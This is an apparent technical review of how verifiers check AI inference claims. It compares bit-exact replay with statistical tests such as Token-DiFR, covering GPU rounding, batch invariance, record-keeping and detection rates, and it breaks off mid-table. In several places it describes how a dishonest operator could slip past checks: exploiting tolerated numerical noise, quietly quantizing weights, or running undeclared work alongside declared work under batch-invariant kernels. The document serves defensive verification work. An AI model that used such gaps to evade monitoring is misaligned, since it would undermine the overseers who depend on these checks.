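# Bitwise replay and statistical verification of AI workloads: what each can detect and where each fails

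## Why can the same AI computation give different bits?

Replay verification checks what an AI data centre computed. The operator of the hardware, called the prover in the literature, declares that it ran a certain model on a certain input and got a certain output. An outside party, the verifier, picks some of these declarations, reruns the computations and compares the results. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, writes the prover's claim as f(x) = y, where f is the computation, x the input and y the output. AI hardware often returns a different y for the same f and x, and the reasons determine what kind of check the verifier can make.

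Researchers consider two different situations. The first is an agreement between rival states to restrain AI development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish confirming that declared uses of AI chips were as claimed from confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Replay helps with the first task. The prover in this situation may well want to cheat, and Cankaya assumes a "covert adversary", the cryptographic term for one who complies only while detection is likely.

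The other situation is commercial. A customer buys inference, the running of a trained model, and wants to know whether the supplier ran the model it advertised. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that serve the Kimi K2 model, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of how the model called tools. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens (the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time), so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. That bug was an accident, and a customer's check should detect accidents as well as fraud.

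In *bitwise replay*, the stricter of the two checks, the verifier reruns the declared computation and requires every compared bit to match. The verifier can compare the output tokens, the probabilities the model gave them, or activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. A single differing bit counts as a mismatch, however little it changes the number. The verifier needs no threshold, but the check is fair only if rerunning an honest prover's computation would produce exactly the same bits.

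In *statistical verification*, the verifier reruns the computation, measures how much the two results differ, and accepts any difference within the range seen in honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues' verifier first collects results from configurations it trusts, which may include several types of GPU, the graphics processors on which most AI runs. It then scores each of the prover's tokens, combines many scores into one number, and raises a flag if that number exceeds a threshold set from the trusted results. A dishonest prover can exploit whatever differences the verifier tolerates, and this concern motivates Cankaya's work.

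### Rounding

Computers store most of an AI model's numbers in floating point, a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, so a sum that needs more digits is rounded. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with three-digit decimals. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but rounding to three digits gives 1250 and loses 3.4. The amount lost depends on the order in which numbers are added, so floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that a + (b + c) can differ from (a + b) + c.

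*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. It uses FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest finite number is 65504. Let a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1. Adding a and b first gives 0, and then adding c gives 1. Adding b and c first should give −65503, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the sum rounds to −65504, and then adding a gives 0.

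Their other example has the form of the sums inside a model, where pairs of numbers are first multiplied and the products then added. Take

A = [65504, 1, −65504, 1] and B = [1, 0.001, 1, 0.001].

The four products are 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001, and their true sum is 0.002. Badash and colleagues report that an L40S, an NVIDIA GPU of the Ada Lovelace generation, returns 0, while an A100, of the Ampere generation, returns 0.0020. The order of addition could produce either answer. Adding the two large products first cancels them and leaves 0.002. The sum is 0 if each small product is first added to a large one, because even in a 32-bit format the representable numbers near 65504 are about 0.004 apart, so the small products are rounded away. Strict left-to-right addition in that format gives 0.001, because the first small product is rounded away but the second is added after the large products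 have cancelled.

What the example shows about these two chips is less certain than its arithmetic. Badash and colleagues also find that Lovelace's matrix circuits have the same structure as Ampere's. As they describe it, the circuits line up all the products with the largest one before adding and cut off whatever is smaller than about 0.002, which would give 0 on both chips. One more bit of internal precision, which they find in Hopper, the H100's generation, would be enough to give 0.00195. So either their description is incomplete, or something outside those circuits, such as a different multiplication program, produced the A100's 0.0020.

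### What fixes the order of addition

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and every number in the resulting matrix is a sum of many products. Programmers call such a sum a reduction, and the order in which the GPU adds the terms is the reduction order.

At the lowest level, the bits depend on the chip's circuits. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply matrices in units called tensor cores. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) modeled these units in software and refined the models until their output matched the real chips' bit for bit on random inputs. A tensor core does not round after each addition, as the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic (IEEE 754) would require, because that would take relatively expensive circuitry. Instead, it adds a block of products at once and rounds the total. A block holds four products on the V100 and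 eight on the A100 for FP16 inputs, where the running total is added in the same step. Badash and colleagues report that Hopper chips add all sixteen products of a comparable operation in one step, while Ampere chips such as the A100 need two steps of eight. Software cannot change the order inside a block. That order can differ between types of chip, but apparently not between chips of the same type. Cankaya rented A100s from two cloud companies, mounted on different kinds of board, and got identical results.

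The order of addition also depends on the software that runs above the tensor core. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, contains many kernels for mathematically the same job so that it can use a fast one in each case. Which one runs depends on the shape of the matrices, the number format and the version of the library. Suppose a GPU has to add up 500 separate lists of 100 numbers. It can give each core whole lists to add from beginning to end. With only one list, this would leave nearly all the cores idle, so a good kernel cuts the list into, say, five pieces of twenty, adds the pieces in parallel and then combines the five subtotals, which changes the order of addition.

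This choice follows fixed rules. In documentation quoted by a user in the NVIDIA forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, NVIDIA promises that a given version of the library returns the same bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. It does not promise the same bits across versions. Elsewhere, NVIDIA warns that the same matrix function may give different bits on a different GPU architecture or with a different number of threads. The rules may not be simple, as Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernel cuBLAS picks for each shape and catalogued the choices instead.

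The remaining mechanism is atomic addition, in which many threads (parallel strands of one program) each add to a shared total as they finish. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is added, but not in what order. The order depends on factors such as which threads are waiting for memory and whether the chip has slowed down to cool. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues took 100 sets of a million numbers and summed each set 10,000 times with a kernel that combines its subtotals atomically, then compared the totals with those from a fixed-order kernel. The deviations approached a Gaussian distribution, but they did not when every number was added atomically, so a checker who assumes that GPU noise is Gaussian may be wrong.

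Results can also differ because GPUs have special circuits that approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. Cankaya measured results up to two units in the last place away from the correctly rounded value. The approximation differs between chip designs, but a given chip always returns the same result for the same input.

### Randomness and dependence on settings

Of these mechanisms, only atomic addition is random. The others give the same bits whenever the hardware, software and matrix shapes are the same. Yet a language model can give different answers to the same question even with greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable token. (Ordinary sampling uses a pseudo-random number to choose between tokens, but a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce that number.) The usual explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, that they finish in an unpredictable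 order, and that adding their results in a different order changes the rounding.

He argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for inference. His simplest evidence is a loop that multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and gets identical bits every time, despite concurrency and rounding. The kernels in a model's forward pass, the computation that leads from input to output, hardly ever need atomic additions, because there is usually enough parallel work without splitting sums and because programmers have found efficient ways to combine subtotals in a fixed order. However, the result for one row of numbers can change when other rows are processed with it. He multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as the top row of a block of 2,048. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the top row's result, but the two results differed by up to 1,669 in an artificial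 example with inputs as large as 1,000. Each result was the same every time the calculation was repeated.

An inference server groups requests that arrive together and runs them in one pass. The number of sequences in the group, called the batch size, varies with traffic. Customers can't see or control that traffic, so the answers look random to them. Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using greedy decoding, and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When He used batch-invariant kernels, whose result for one sequence does not depend on how many others are processed with it, all 1,000 texts were identical. This comparison is the best support for his thesis that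 varying batch size causes the differences, because random thread timing would still have produced different texts.

A prover can record the batch size for a verifier to reuse, but nobody can replay the timing of a race between threads. Cankaya's earlier post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* (2025), reports tests of inference in dozens of set-ups. In nearly all of them, the same settings gave the same bits, and differences between settings were "consistent, not random". The 2026 paper traces the exceptions to atomic additions in certain kernels that unpack quantized weights (model parameters stored in fewer bits).

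Inference was deterministic for most of the kernels that He and Cankaya tried, but not in every reported case. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, reports that four of 20 repetitions of an inference on unchanged input produced different tokens. The paper attributes this to the order of floating-point operations on the GPU but does not identify the kernel responsible. A verifier who relies on determinism should first test for it by running the prover's own software twice.

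### How the work is arranged

Several ordinary decisions about how to run a model change the shapes of its matrices, which changes the reduction order. The December post groups these decisions with hardware, software and number format under the term "production method", which covers everything about how an output was produced except the model and the input.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one pass, using a matrix with one row for every token of every sequence. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the matrix has only one row per sequence. With eight prompts of 1,000 tokens each, the matrix has 8,000 rows in prefill and eight in decode. The formulas are the same in both phases, but the library may well run different kernels. Adding a ninth prompt changes the matrix shape in both phases. This tends not to matter for long sequences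 in prefill, and in Cankaya's tests the choice of kernel stabilized above roughly 4,000 tokens. It matters more when the matrix has only a handful of rows, as in decode.

Attention, the step in which a model combines information from the preceding tokens, sums over those tokens, so the sum gets longer as the text grows. Attention kernels process the tokens in blocks. In Horace He's example, a block holds up to 32 tokens, and there are 80 tokens already in memory and 48 new ones. A kernel that handles old and new tokens separately needs three blocks for the old and two for the new, while one that processes all 128 together needs four. An engine that processes a long prompt in portions can therefore round differently from one that processes it all at once.

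In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other items in a batch affected the output bits, but their contents never did. Karvonen and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. These models send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and if the sub-networks have limited capacity, a token's route can depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

Large models also run across several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs share the arithmetic of each layer, so different chips may compute parts of the same sum, which the system then adds together. Using four GPUs instead of two therefore changes the reduction order. Pipeline parallelism places whole layers on different GPUs, and each GPU passes its finished numbers to the next. This should not affect rounding, and it did not when Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 on one, two and four A100s.

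### From the last bit to a different word

Most of these differences are minute. They become visible when a model has to commit itself to a token. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and greedy decoding takes the highest. Let z₁ be the logit of the leading token and z₂ that of a rival, and let another way of running the computation shift them by d₁ and d₂. As *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states the condition, the rival wins exactly when

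d₂ − d₁ > z₁ − z₂.

If both logits move by the same amount in the same direction, their order stays the same. If the gap between them is 0.1, the rival overtakes the leader when the rival rises by 0.06 and the leader falls by 0.06.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports an experiment in which batching changed a model's preferred token only at near-ties. The experiment ran a small Qwen model on fixed texts, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and compared the preferred token at 32,640 positions. The token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), all among the 1,405 where the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts one at a time again changed nothing.

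If flips were independent, a rate of 0.19% per token would put at least one flip in about a fifth of 128-token answers, and the first flip changes the context for every token after it. Khan and Navin Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, found a much higher figure for another small Qwen model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Of 150 answers of up to 128 tokens, 104 changed when the model handled four prompts at once instead of one, while none of the 60 answers they simply generated again changed. Across this and two other ways of arranging the work, the first differing token always fell where the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart. About one position in nine is that close, so a long answer has many places where a token could flip.

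The number format probably accounts for much of the contrast. The experiment with fixed texts used FP16, which keeps 11 significant bits. Bfloat16 keeps only 8, so its rounding steps are eight times as coarse. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) compares formats directly. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the runs had diverged. In FP16, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. In a 32-bit format, none of the 5,610 cases per model diverged.

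Changing several settings at once can change the results by much more than the last bit. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) asked the same Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, using three combinations of inference engine, attention software and GPU. The relative probabilities of the two possible answers were 0.38 and 0.62 on the first combination, equal on the second, and 0.56 and 0.44 on the third. A customer comparing all three could reasonably suspect that one of them was serving a different model.

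After such a flip, the two runs continue from different texts, so their later positions are no longer comparable. Cankaya therefore fed the same fixed tokens into both runs when comparing decode runs, a technique known as teacher forcing. Every position then starts from the same context, so any remaining difference comes from the arithmetic.

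## What must be known for a replay on matching hardware to be exact?

If settings alone determine an output's bits, a verifier who copies every setting should get the same bits as the prover. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this on NVIDIA GPUs rented from the cloud companies RunPod and Vast.ai. The tests used unmodified versions of two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, with the flags that force deterministic behavior left off. Most prompts were ordinary text of about 10,000 tokens, and decode comparisons used teacher forcing.

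Cankaya measured the gap between two runs as an L2 distance. Each run yields a list of numbers, such as the activations at one layer or the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to tokens). For two lists a and b, the distance is

‖a − b‖₂ = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …].

No square is negative, so the distance is zero only if every pair of numbers is equal.

Cankaya found that the distance was exactly zero in both prefill and decode when the GPU type, software, quantization, parallelism and batch size were held fixed. The tests covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in formats from 16 bits down to 4, and the only exceptions were among models with integer weights. Three mixture-of-experts models, split across several GPUs, gave identical log-probabilities on every repeat with contexts of around 120,000 tokens. This is a demanding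 case because a single rounding difference anywhere in so long a context could have affected the result.

The vLLM tests were slightly less strict than the others. With Transformers, Cankaya could compare activations directly, but vLLM's public interface gives access only to log-probabilities, which the model computes at the end of a pass. Equal log-probabilities make it likely, but not certain, that all the earlier activations were equal too.

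### Which GPUs match

To find out how similar two GPUs must be, Cankaya ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in FP16 on seven NVIDIA products, ten times on each, with a 1,134-token prompt. All ten runs on each product matched. The table shows the distances between products at batch size one, and products that matched exactly share a row. It also gives each product's compute capability, which is NVIDIA's version number for a chip's features and instructions, as listed in NVIDIA's *CUDA GPU Compute Capability*.

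| GPUs | Compute capability | Distance to A100 | to A40 | to L40S | to H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 SXM4, A100 PCIe | 8.0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.526 |
| A40 | 8.6 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| L40S | 8.9 | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.456 |
| H100 NVL, H100 PCIe, H200 | 9.0 | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0.456 | 0 |

An H200 can therefore stand in for an H100, at least on this workload, despite having different memory, but an A40 cannot stand in for an A100, even though NVIDIA sells both as Ampere. Cankaya attributes every nonzero distance to crossing an architecture boundary, which is true only if "architecture" means compute capability rather than generation name. The A100 has compute capability 8.0 and the A40 has 8.6. Throughout the table, two products agree if and only if they have the same compute capability.

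The table does not show whether the differences come from the chips' circuits or from the kernels that the library selects for each chip. Badash and colleagues found that Ada Lovelace chips such as the L40S add numbers the same way as Ampere chips such as the A100. That would point to the kernels as the source of at least the difference between those two chips.

Equal compute capability does not guarantee identical bits, because NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* guide promises them only if the GPUs also have the same number of cores, or streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The H200 has 132 SMs, according to the University of Utah CHPC's *GPU Hardware Overview*, while a set of NVIDIA teaching slides (2024) lists 114 for an H100 with 80 GB of memory. Some of the agreement in the table therefore probably goes beyond what NVIDIA promises. Cankaya saw the same pattern at batch sizes of two and four, but these tests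 cover few matrix shapes, and for another shape the library might split a sum according to the number of SMs. A verifier would do best to use the prover's exact GPU product, or to test the substitute on the declared workload first.

### What the prover has to record

Cankaya concludes that a verifier can reproduce the bits, provided no kernel uses atomic additions, from a record of five things:

1. the type of GPU;
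2. the exact weights, in the quantized form that the prover ran;
3. the parallelism, separately for prefill and decode;
4. the software versions and any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each forward pass.

The list covers only what affects rounding. To reproduce sampled tokens, the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the seed.

The second item requires more than the original weights because two quantization tools can turn the same weights into different 4-bit numbers. The third item has two parts because operators may run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs and split the work differently in each group.

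Software versions affect activations less consistently. On A100s, Cankaya found identical activations at all 29 sampled layers under versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. But between versions 11.8 and 12.1, a Qwen model's activations differed by 1–5%, measured as the L2 distance divided by the size of the activations. The difference is much larger than one rounding error because each layer passes its errors on to the next. Cankaya attributes the change to cuBLAS selecting different kernels. The evidence is NVIDIA's release notes, which list changes to the kernel catalog in version 12.0 and none for the A100 in 12.9.

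Recording every software detail takes far less work than finding out which ones affect the bits. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared kernel configurations that compute the same sums. On one model, two settings of an attention kernel's tile width (the size of the blocks into which it cuts its matrices) gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities. On another, 18 configurations of the kernel for the expert sub-networks all produced exactly the same bits as the engine's default for deterministic runs. Nothing in the source code indicated either result. Measuring every configuration of a single attention kernel, FlashAttention-3, would have taken a machine with four GPUs almost five days.

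Matching version numbers can also be insufficient for an exact replay. NVIDIA guarantees identical bits from cuBLAS only while one stream, a queue of work for the GPU, is active. With several streams, cuBLAS may choose different internal implementations unless the programmer assigns each stream its own workspace or sets an environment variable. Cankaya's runs agreed without either precaution, but a prover with more complex software should record these settings too.

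The first four items seldom change while a service runs, so one record can cover many requests. Batch size changes constantly, but the prover needs to record only one integer per pass. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on SGLang, another inference engine, altered its final answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. However, a wrong batch size does not always change the bits. In decode, Cankaya sometimes got identical results from neighboring sizes such as four and five, though less often as the sequences grew longer.

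The batch size alone is not enough for an exact replay under continuous batching, in which an engine admits new requests and releases finished ones at every step instead of waiting for a whole group to finish. Suppose one pass combines seven sequences in decode with a new 1,000-token prompt in prefill. The matrix then has 1,007 rows, but a verifier who knew only that the batch size was eight might run a matrix with eight rows. Cankaya says that when an engine mixes the two phases like this, the prover must also record the phase and length of every sequence in the pass.

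Xin and colleagues' analysis of vLLM and SGLang suggests that some engines need a fuller record even when they keep the phases separate. Their kernel-selection code reads the lengths of the stored contexts as well as the number of tokens in the batch, so the lengths of neighboring sequences may matter even in pure decode. Many engines also cache the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. Like processing a prompt in portions, this can change the rounding in attention, so a verifier who processes the whole text in one pass could get a mismatch from an honest prover. To avoid this, the verifier would need to know which tokens came from the cache, and probably also how the engine first computed their results.

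In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) wants researchers to state a longer list of conditions with every result. It includes the prompt, the scoring method, the decoding settings and the workload, and Verma warns that revisions of the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and of the chat template (the fixed text around a user's message) can also change results. Verma wants others to be able to interpret a benchmark score, which requires more than reproducing a computation. A prover who records the input as tokens does not need to record the tokenizer or the template, because the tokens already reflect both. The attention software, however, belongs in both lists. When Verma changed only that software within one engine, the generated text changed for 39–55% of prompts.

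Few researchers keep such records now. Verma cites a survey that found 9,018 machine-learning papers that used locally run language models. Of the papers with no released code, only about 36% named the inference engine.

### The exception: atomic additions

Even a complete record does not make a replay exact if a kernel adds numbers in a random order. In Cankaya's tests, some models with integer weights gave different log-probabilities on every run, although no setting had changed. These models store their weights as small integers, which a dequantization kernel converts back to floating point for the multiplication.

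Cankaya isolated the cause with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Repeated runs agreed when the weights were quantized with AWQ, a common method. With GPTQ, another quantization method, they agreed as long as vLLM used the Marlin kernel. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on the ExLlama kernel, and repeated runs diverged in both prefill and decode. Only the kernel changed between the two GPTQ tests, so neither the model nor the 4-bit format can be the cause. The source code explains the divergence, since ExLlama's threads add their partial results to the output with atomic additions. Cankaya traced the same divergence in a much larger model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, to its 4-bit dequantization.

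Recording more settings would not help here, so the practical remedy is for the prover to use another kernel, such as Marlin. The verifier must therefore know which kernel ran as well as the format of the weights. Sometimes the choice of kernel depends on a single option. For example, a few cuBLAS routines have a faster version with atomic additions, which the programmer must turn on. Atomic additions are more of a problem in training, where several backward-pass kernels use them.

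### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A prover who uses batch-invariant kernels doesn't have to record the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method in Horace He's article for Thinking Machines is to compile one kernel configuration and use it for every matrix shape. The GPU then adds up the products for each row in the same order whether the matrix has one row or two thousand.

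Attention is harder because the sum over earlier tokens can be very long and must be split among many GPU cores. An ordinary kernel sets the number of pieces to keep the cores busy, then divides the tokens evenly. It might cut 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and five pieces of 200 another, with different rounding. In He's kernel, the size of a piece is fixed instead of the number of pieces. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else is in the batch.

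These kernels are slower because a configuration that suits large batches leaves much of the GPU idle on small ones. The throughput loss of about 20% that Cankaya cites from He is for the matrix-multiplication kernel alone, compared with cuBLAS. In He's test of a whole server, which produced 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM. He had not tried hard to optimize that version and attributed much of the slowdown to the attention software.

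Deterministic modes have since become part of the standard engines, but they are still slow. Xin and colleagues ran two models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, on four H100s. Each output token took 1.59–6.34 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode as in its normal mode, and 2.83–10.3 times as long in vLLM's. A single deterministic request can also slow the rest of its batch. *LLM-42* (2026), which presents an alternative to these modes, reports that the throughput of 11 requests fell by 56% when just one of them needed a deterministic answer.

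DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reports much better results in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model with "minimal performance overhead" and calls the overhead in decode negligible. DeepSeek is assessing its own work, but other recent results make it plausible that batch invariance need not be slow. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because engines switch between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that determine the choice of kernel and fixes them before the service starts. When tuned to each load, it took 1.04–1.17 times as long per token as the normal engines, and its runs could be replayed bit for bit in different batches.

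A prover can also keep the ordinary kernels and pad their input matrices to a fixed shape. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the kernels then only need to be position-invariant, so that a sequence's result does not depend on its place in the batch or on its neighbors' contents. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that a fixed shape added 5.4–6.9% to vLLM's running time in batches of four, whereas vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

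vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. It now works on NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher, which includes the A100, and on some AMD and Intel hardware. It previously required at least 9.0, the H100's level. Under tensor parallelism, the mode still doesn't cover matrices of certain unusual sizes, but this affects none of the models the developers have validated.

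Besides its overhead, batch invariance has a disadvantage for a verifier. The output contains no evidence of the batch size, so a prover could process undeclared sequences alongside the declared ones without changing a bit of their outputs. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could instead require kernels whose rounding depends on whatever property the verifier wants to check.

### One hash in place of the activations

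Keeping every activation for later comparison would be impractical. In one of Cankaya's tests, one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model produced about 71 million numbers for a 4,000-token text. At two bytes per number, that is about 142 megabytes. The model has 36 such blocks, so the attention activations alone would take up about 5 gigabytes for one text.

Cankaya proposes that the prover instead keep a cryptographic hash of one late activation vector. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the data gives a different string. Nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same hash. The prover hands over the hash when declaring the work, before learning which computations the verifier will check. To check a computation, the verifier reruns it, hashes the same vector and compares the two hashes.

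A suitable vector to hash is the last layer's activation for the last token of a long sequence. Through attention, it depends on the numbers stored for all the earlier tokens, which were computed by the layers below. If the prover had used a different weight or reduction order early on, the rounding would very probably have changed at least one bit of this vector, and therefore the hash.

A change affects the hash only if it alters the vector. For instance, when batch sizes of four and five give the same bits, they also give the same hash. The next token is chosen after the vector is computed, so the verifier must check that choice separately by continuing the replay to the declared output.

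A hash also cannot show how far apart two results are, because vectors that differ in one bit have hashes as different as those of unrelated vectors. A verifier whose GPUs do not match the prover's will nearly always get mismatched hashes, so it needs either the numbers themselves or a summary that preserves distances, such as the projection Karvonen and colleagues use.

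## How does a statistical test judge an output when the hardware differs?

A verifier without the prover's type of GPU will almost never reproduce the prover's bits, so it must judge whether a difference is small enough to come from rounding. Karvonen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The prover and verifier first agree on a specification that covers the model and its weights, the number format, the sampling settings and the random seed. The null hypothesis is that the prover followed the specification and the two results differ only by harmless numerical noise. The alternative is that the prover did something else, such as running a version of the model that needs less compute.

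The verifier recomputes the outputs, combines the differences into one score and compares it with the scores of honest runs. Like Cankaya in the decode comparisons, it uses teacher forcing, which means it feeds the prompt and the prover's answer into the model as a single text instead of generating its own answer. One prefill pass then gives the logits at every position, whereas the prover needed about 500 decode steps to write a 500-token answer. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. This method adds some noise because prefill and decode run different kernels. When Karvonen and colleagues generated and checked text on the same H200 set-up, slightly under 1% of the tokens from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still differed.

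### Scoring a token under a shared seed

Language models usually sample their tokens at random, so without a fixed seed the prover could choose among many valid answers. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"), fixes the seed, which removes most of that choice.

The method relies on how engines such as vLLM sample. From the seed, the engine generates one noise number gᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. It multiplies the noise by the temperature T, the setting that controls how random the output is, and adds the result to the token's logit ℓᵢ:

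zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

The engine outputs the token with the highest sum of logit and noise. Over many seeds, each token is chosen at a rate equal to its probability, but for given logits, any one seed determines a single token. A verifier who knows the seed can generate the same noise, so the verifier and the engine can choose different tokens only if their logits differ.

Let t be the token the prover claims and t* the winner in the verifier's own calculation. The token's score is the gap between their totals:

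δ = z(t*) − z(t).

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. Otherwise, it measures how far rounding would have to move the logits to explain the prover's choice.

Suppose a text has reached "They walked down to the", the temperature is 1, and three tokens are in play.

| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise from the seed | Total | Score if the prover claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
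| lake | 4.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| sea | 3.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

The verifier expects "river". The prover's GPU rounds differently and computes logits of 4.94 for "river" and 4.66 for "lake". Adding the same noise gives totals of 5.14 and 5.16, so an honest prover outputs "lake" and gets a score of 0.1. An honest prover would output "sea" only if rounding closed a gap eleven times as large.

Without the seed, "sea" would look unremarkable. The logits alone give the three tokens probabilities of about 55%, 37% and 8%, so a correctly run model would sample "sea" about once in twelve attempts.

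### Pooling and extreme values

A single score of 0.1 is weak evidence, so the verifier averages over many tokens. On the Llama model, scores from honest runs averaged 0.00 to two decimals. When the prover stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, the average rose to 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.21 across tokens. If the scores were independent, the average of 300 of them would have a standard deviation of 0.21/√300, or about 0.012. An average of 0.04 would then be more than three standard deviations above zero, even though most individual scores are zero.

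A single infinite score makes the average infinite, and honest runs can produce one. Many services let the model choose only among its most likely tokens. Karvonen and colleagues kept at most the top 50 and cut off the tail beyond 95% of the total probability. A token just inside the cut-off on the prover's GPU can be just outside it on the verifier's. The verifier would never have chosen that token, so the token gets an infinite score. At most 0.12% of tokens had infinite scores in honest vLLM runs, compared with about 1% with 4-bit weights.

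The verifier therefore caps every score. Karvonen and colleagues set the cap at a high percentile of the honest scores and found that the 99.9th percentile generally works well for detecting quantization. A well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold.

Their data on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, suggest why the cap matters so much. Honest runs on A100s had an average score of 0.02 when checked on an H200. Runs on an H200 that stored the attention cache (the model's saved results for earlier tokens) in 8 bits, which the specification did not allow, had the same average. But one in a thousand honest scores exceeded 4.02, compared with 1.80 for the 8-bit cache. Much of the honest divergence came from a few very large scores, which a cap reduces without changing the many small ones.

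### What Token-DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues had three models each answer 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens. The verifier always used the reference set-up, vLLM on one H200 in bfloat16. The provers used this set-up, four other honest set-ups, and several that broke the specification. The table gives the share of tokens on which prover and verifier agreed.

| Prover's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
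|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM (the reference) | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Four H200s with tensor parallelism | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| One A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Four A100s with tensor parallelism | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| One H200, Hugging Face instead of vLLM | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit attention cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Karvonen and colleagues emphasize that more than 98% of tokens match under a shared seed, and that where tokens differ, there are typically only two or three alternatives. However, the match rate is 98% or lower for two of the honest set-ups on the largest model. Much of the agreement also arises because text is predictable, since at least three quarters of the tokens match even with the wrong seed (last row). Both GPU types are NVIDIA data-center chips, so the experiment provides no evidence about a prover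 and verifier whose chips come from different manufacturers.

Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of cheating batches that a test catches against the share of honest batches it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen cheating batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Their main result is an AUC of 0.9993 for 4-bit weights within 300 output tokens, so the honest batch scored higher in about seven of every 10,000 pairs.

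An ordinary AUC includes thresholds that no verifier would use because they flag many honest provers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also report an AUC limited to thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, scaled so that chance is again 0.5. The next table gives the ordinary AUC and then the stricter one for Qwen3-30B-A3B, their hardest case.

| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
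|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 | 0.528 / 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 0.556 / 0.498 |
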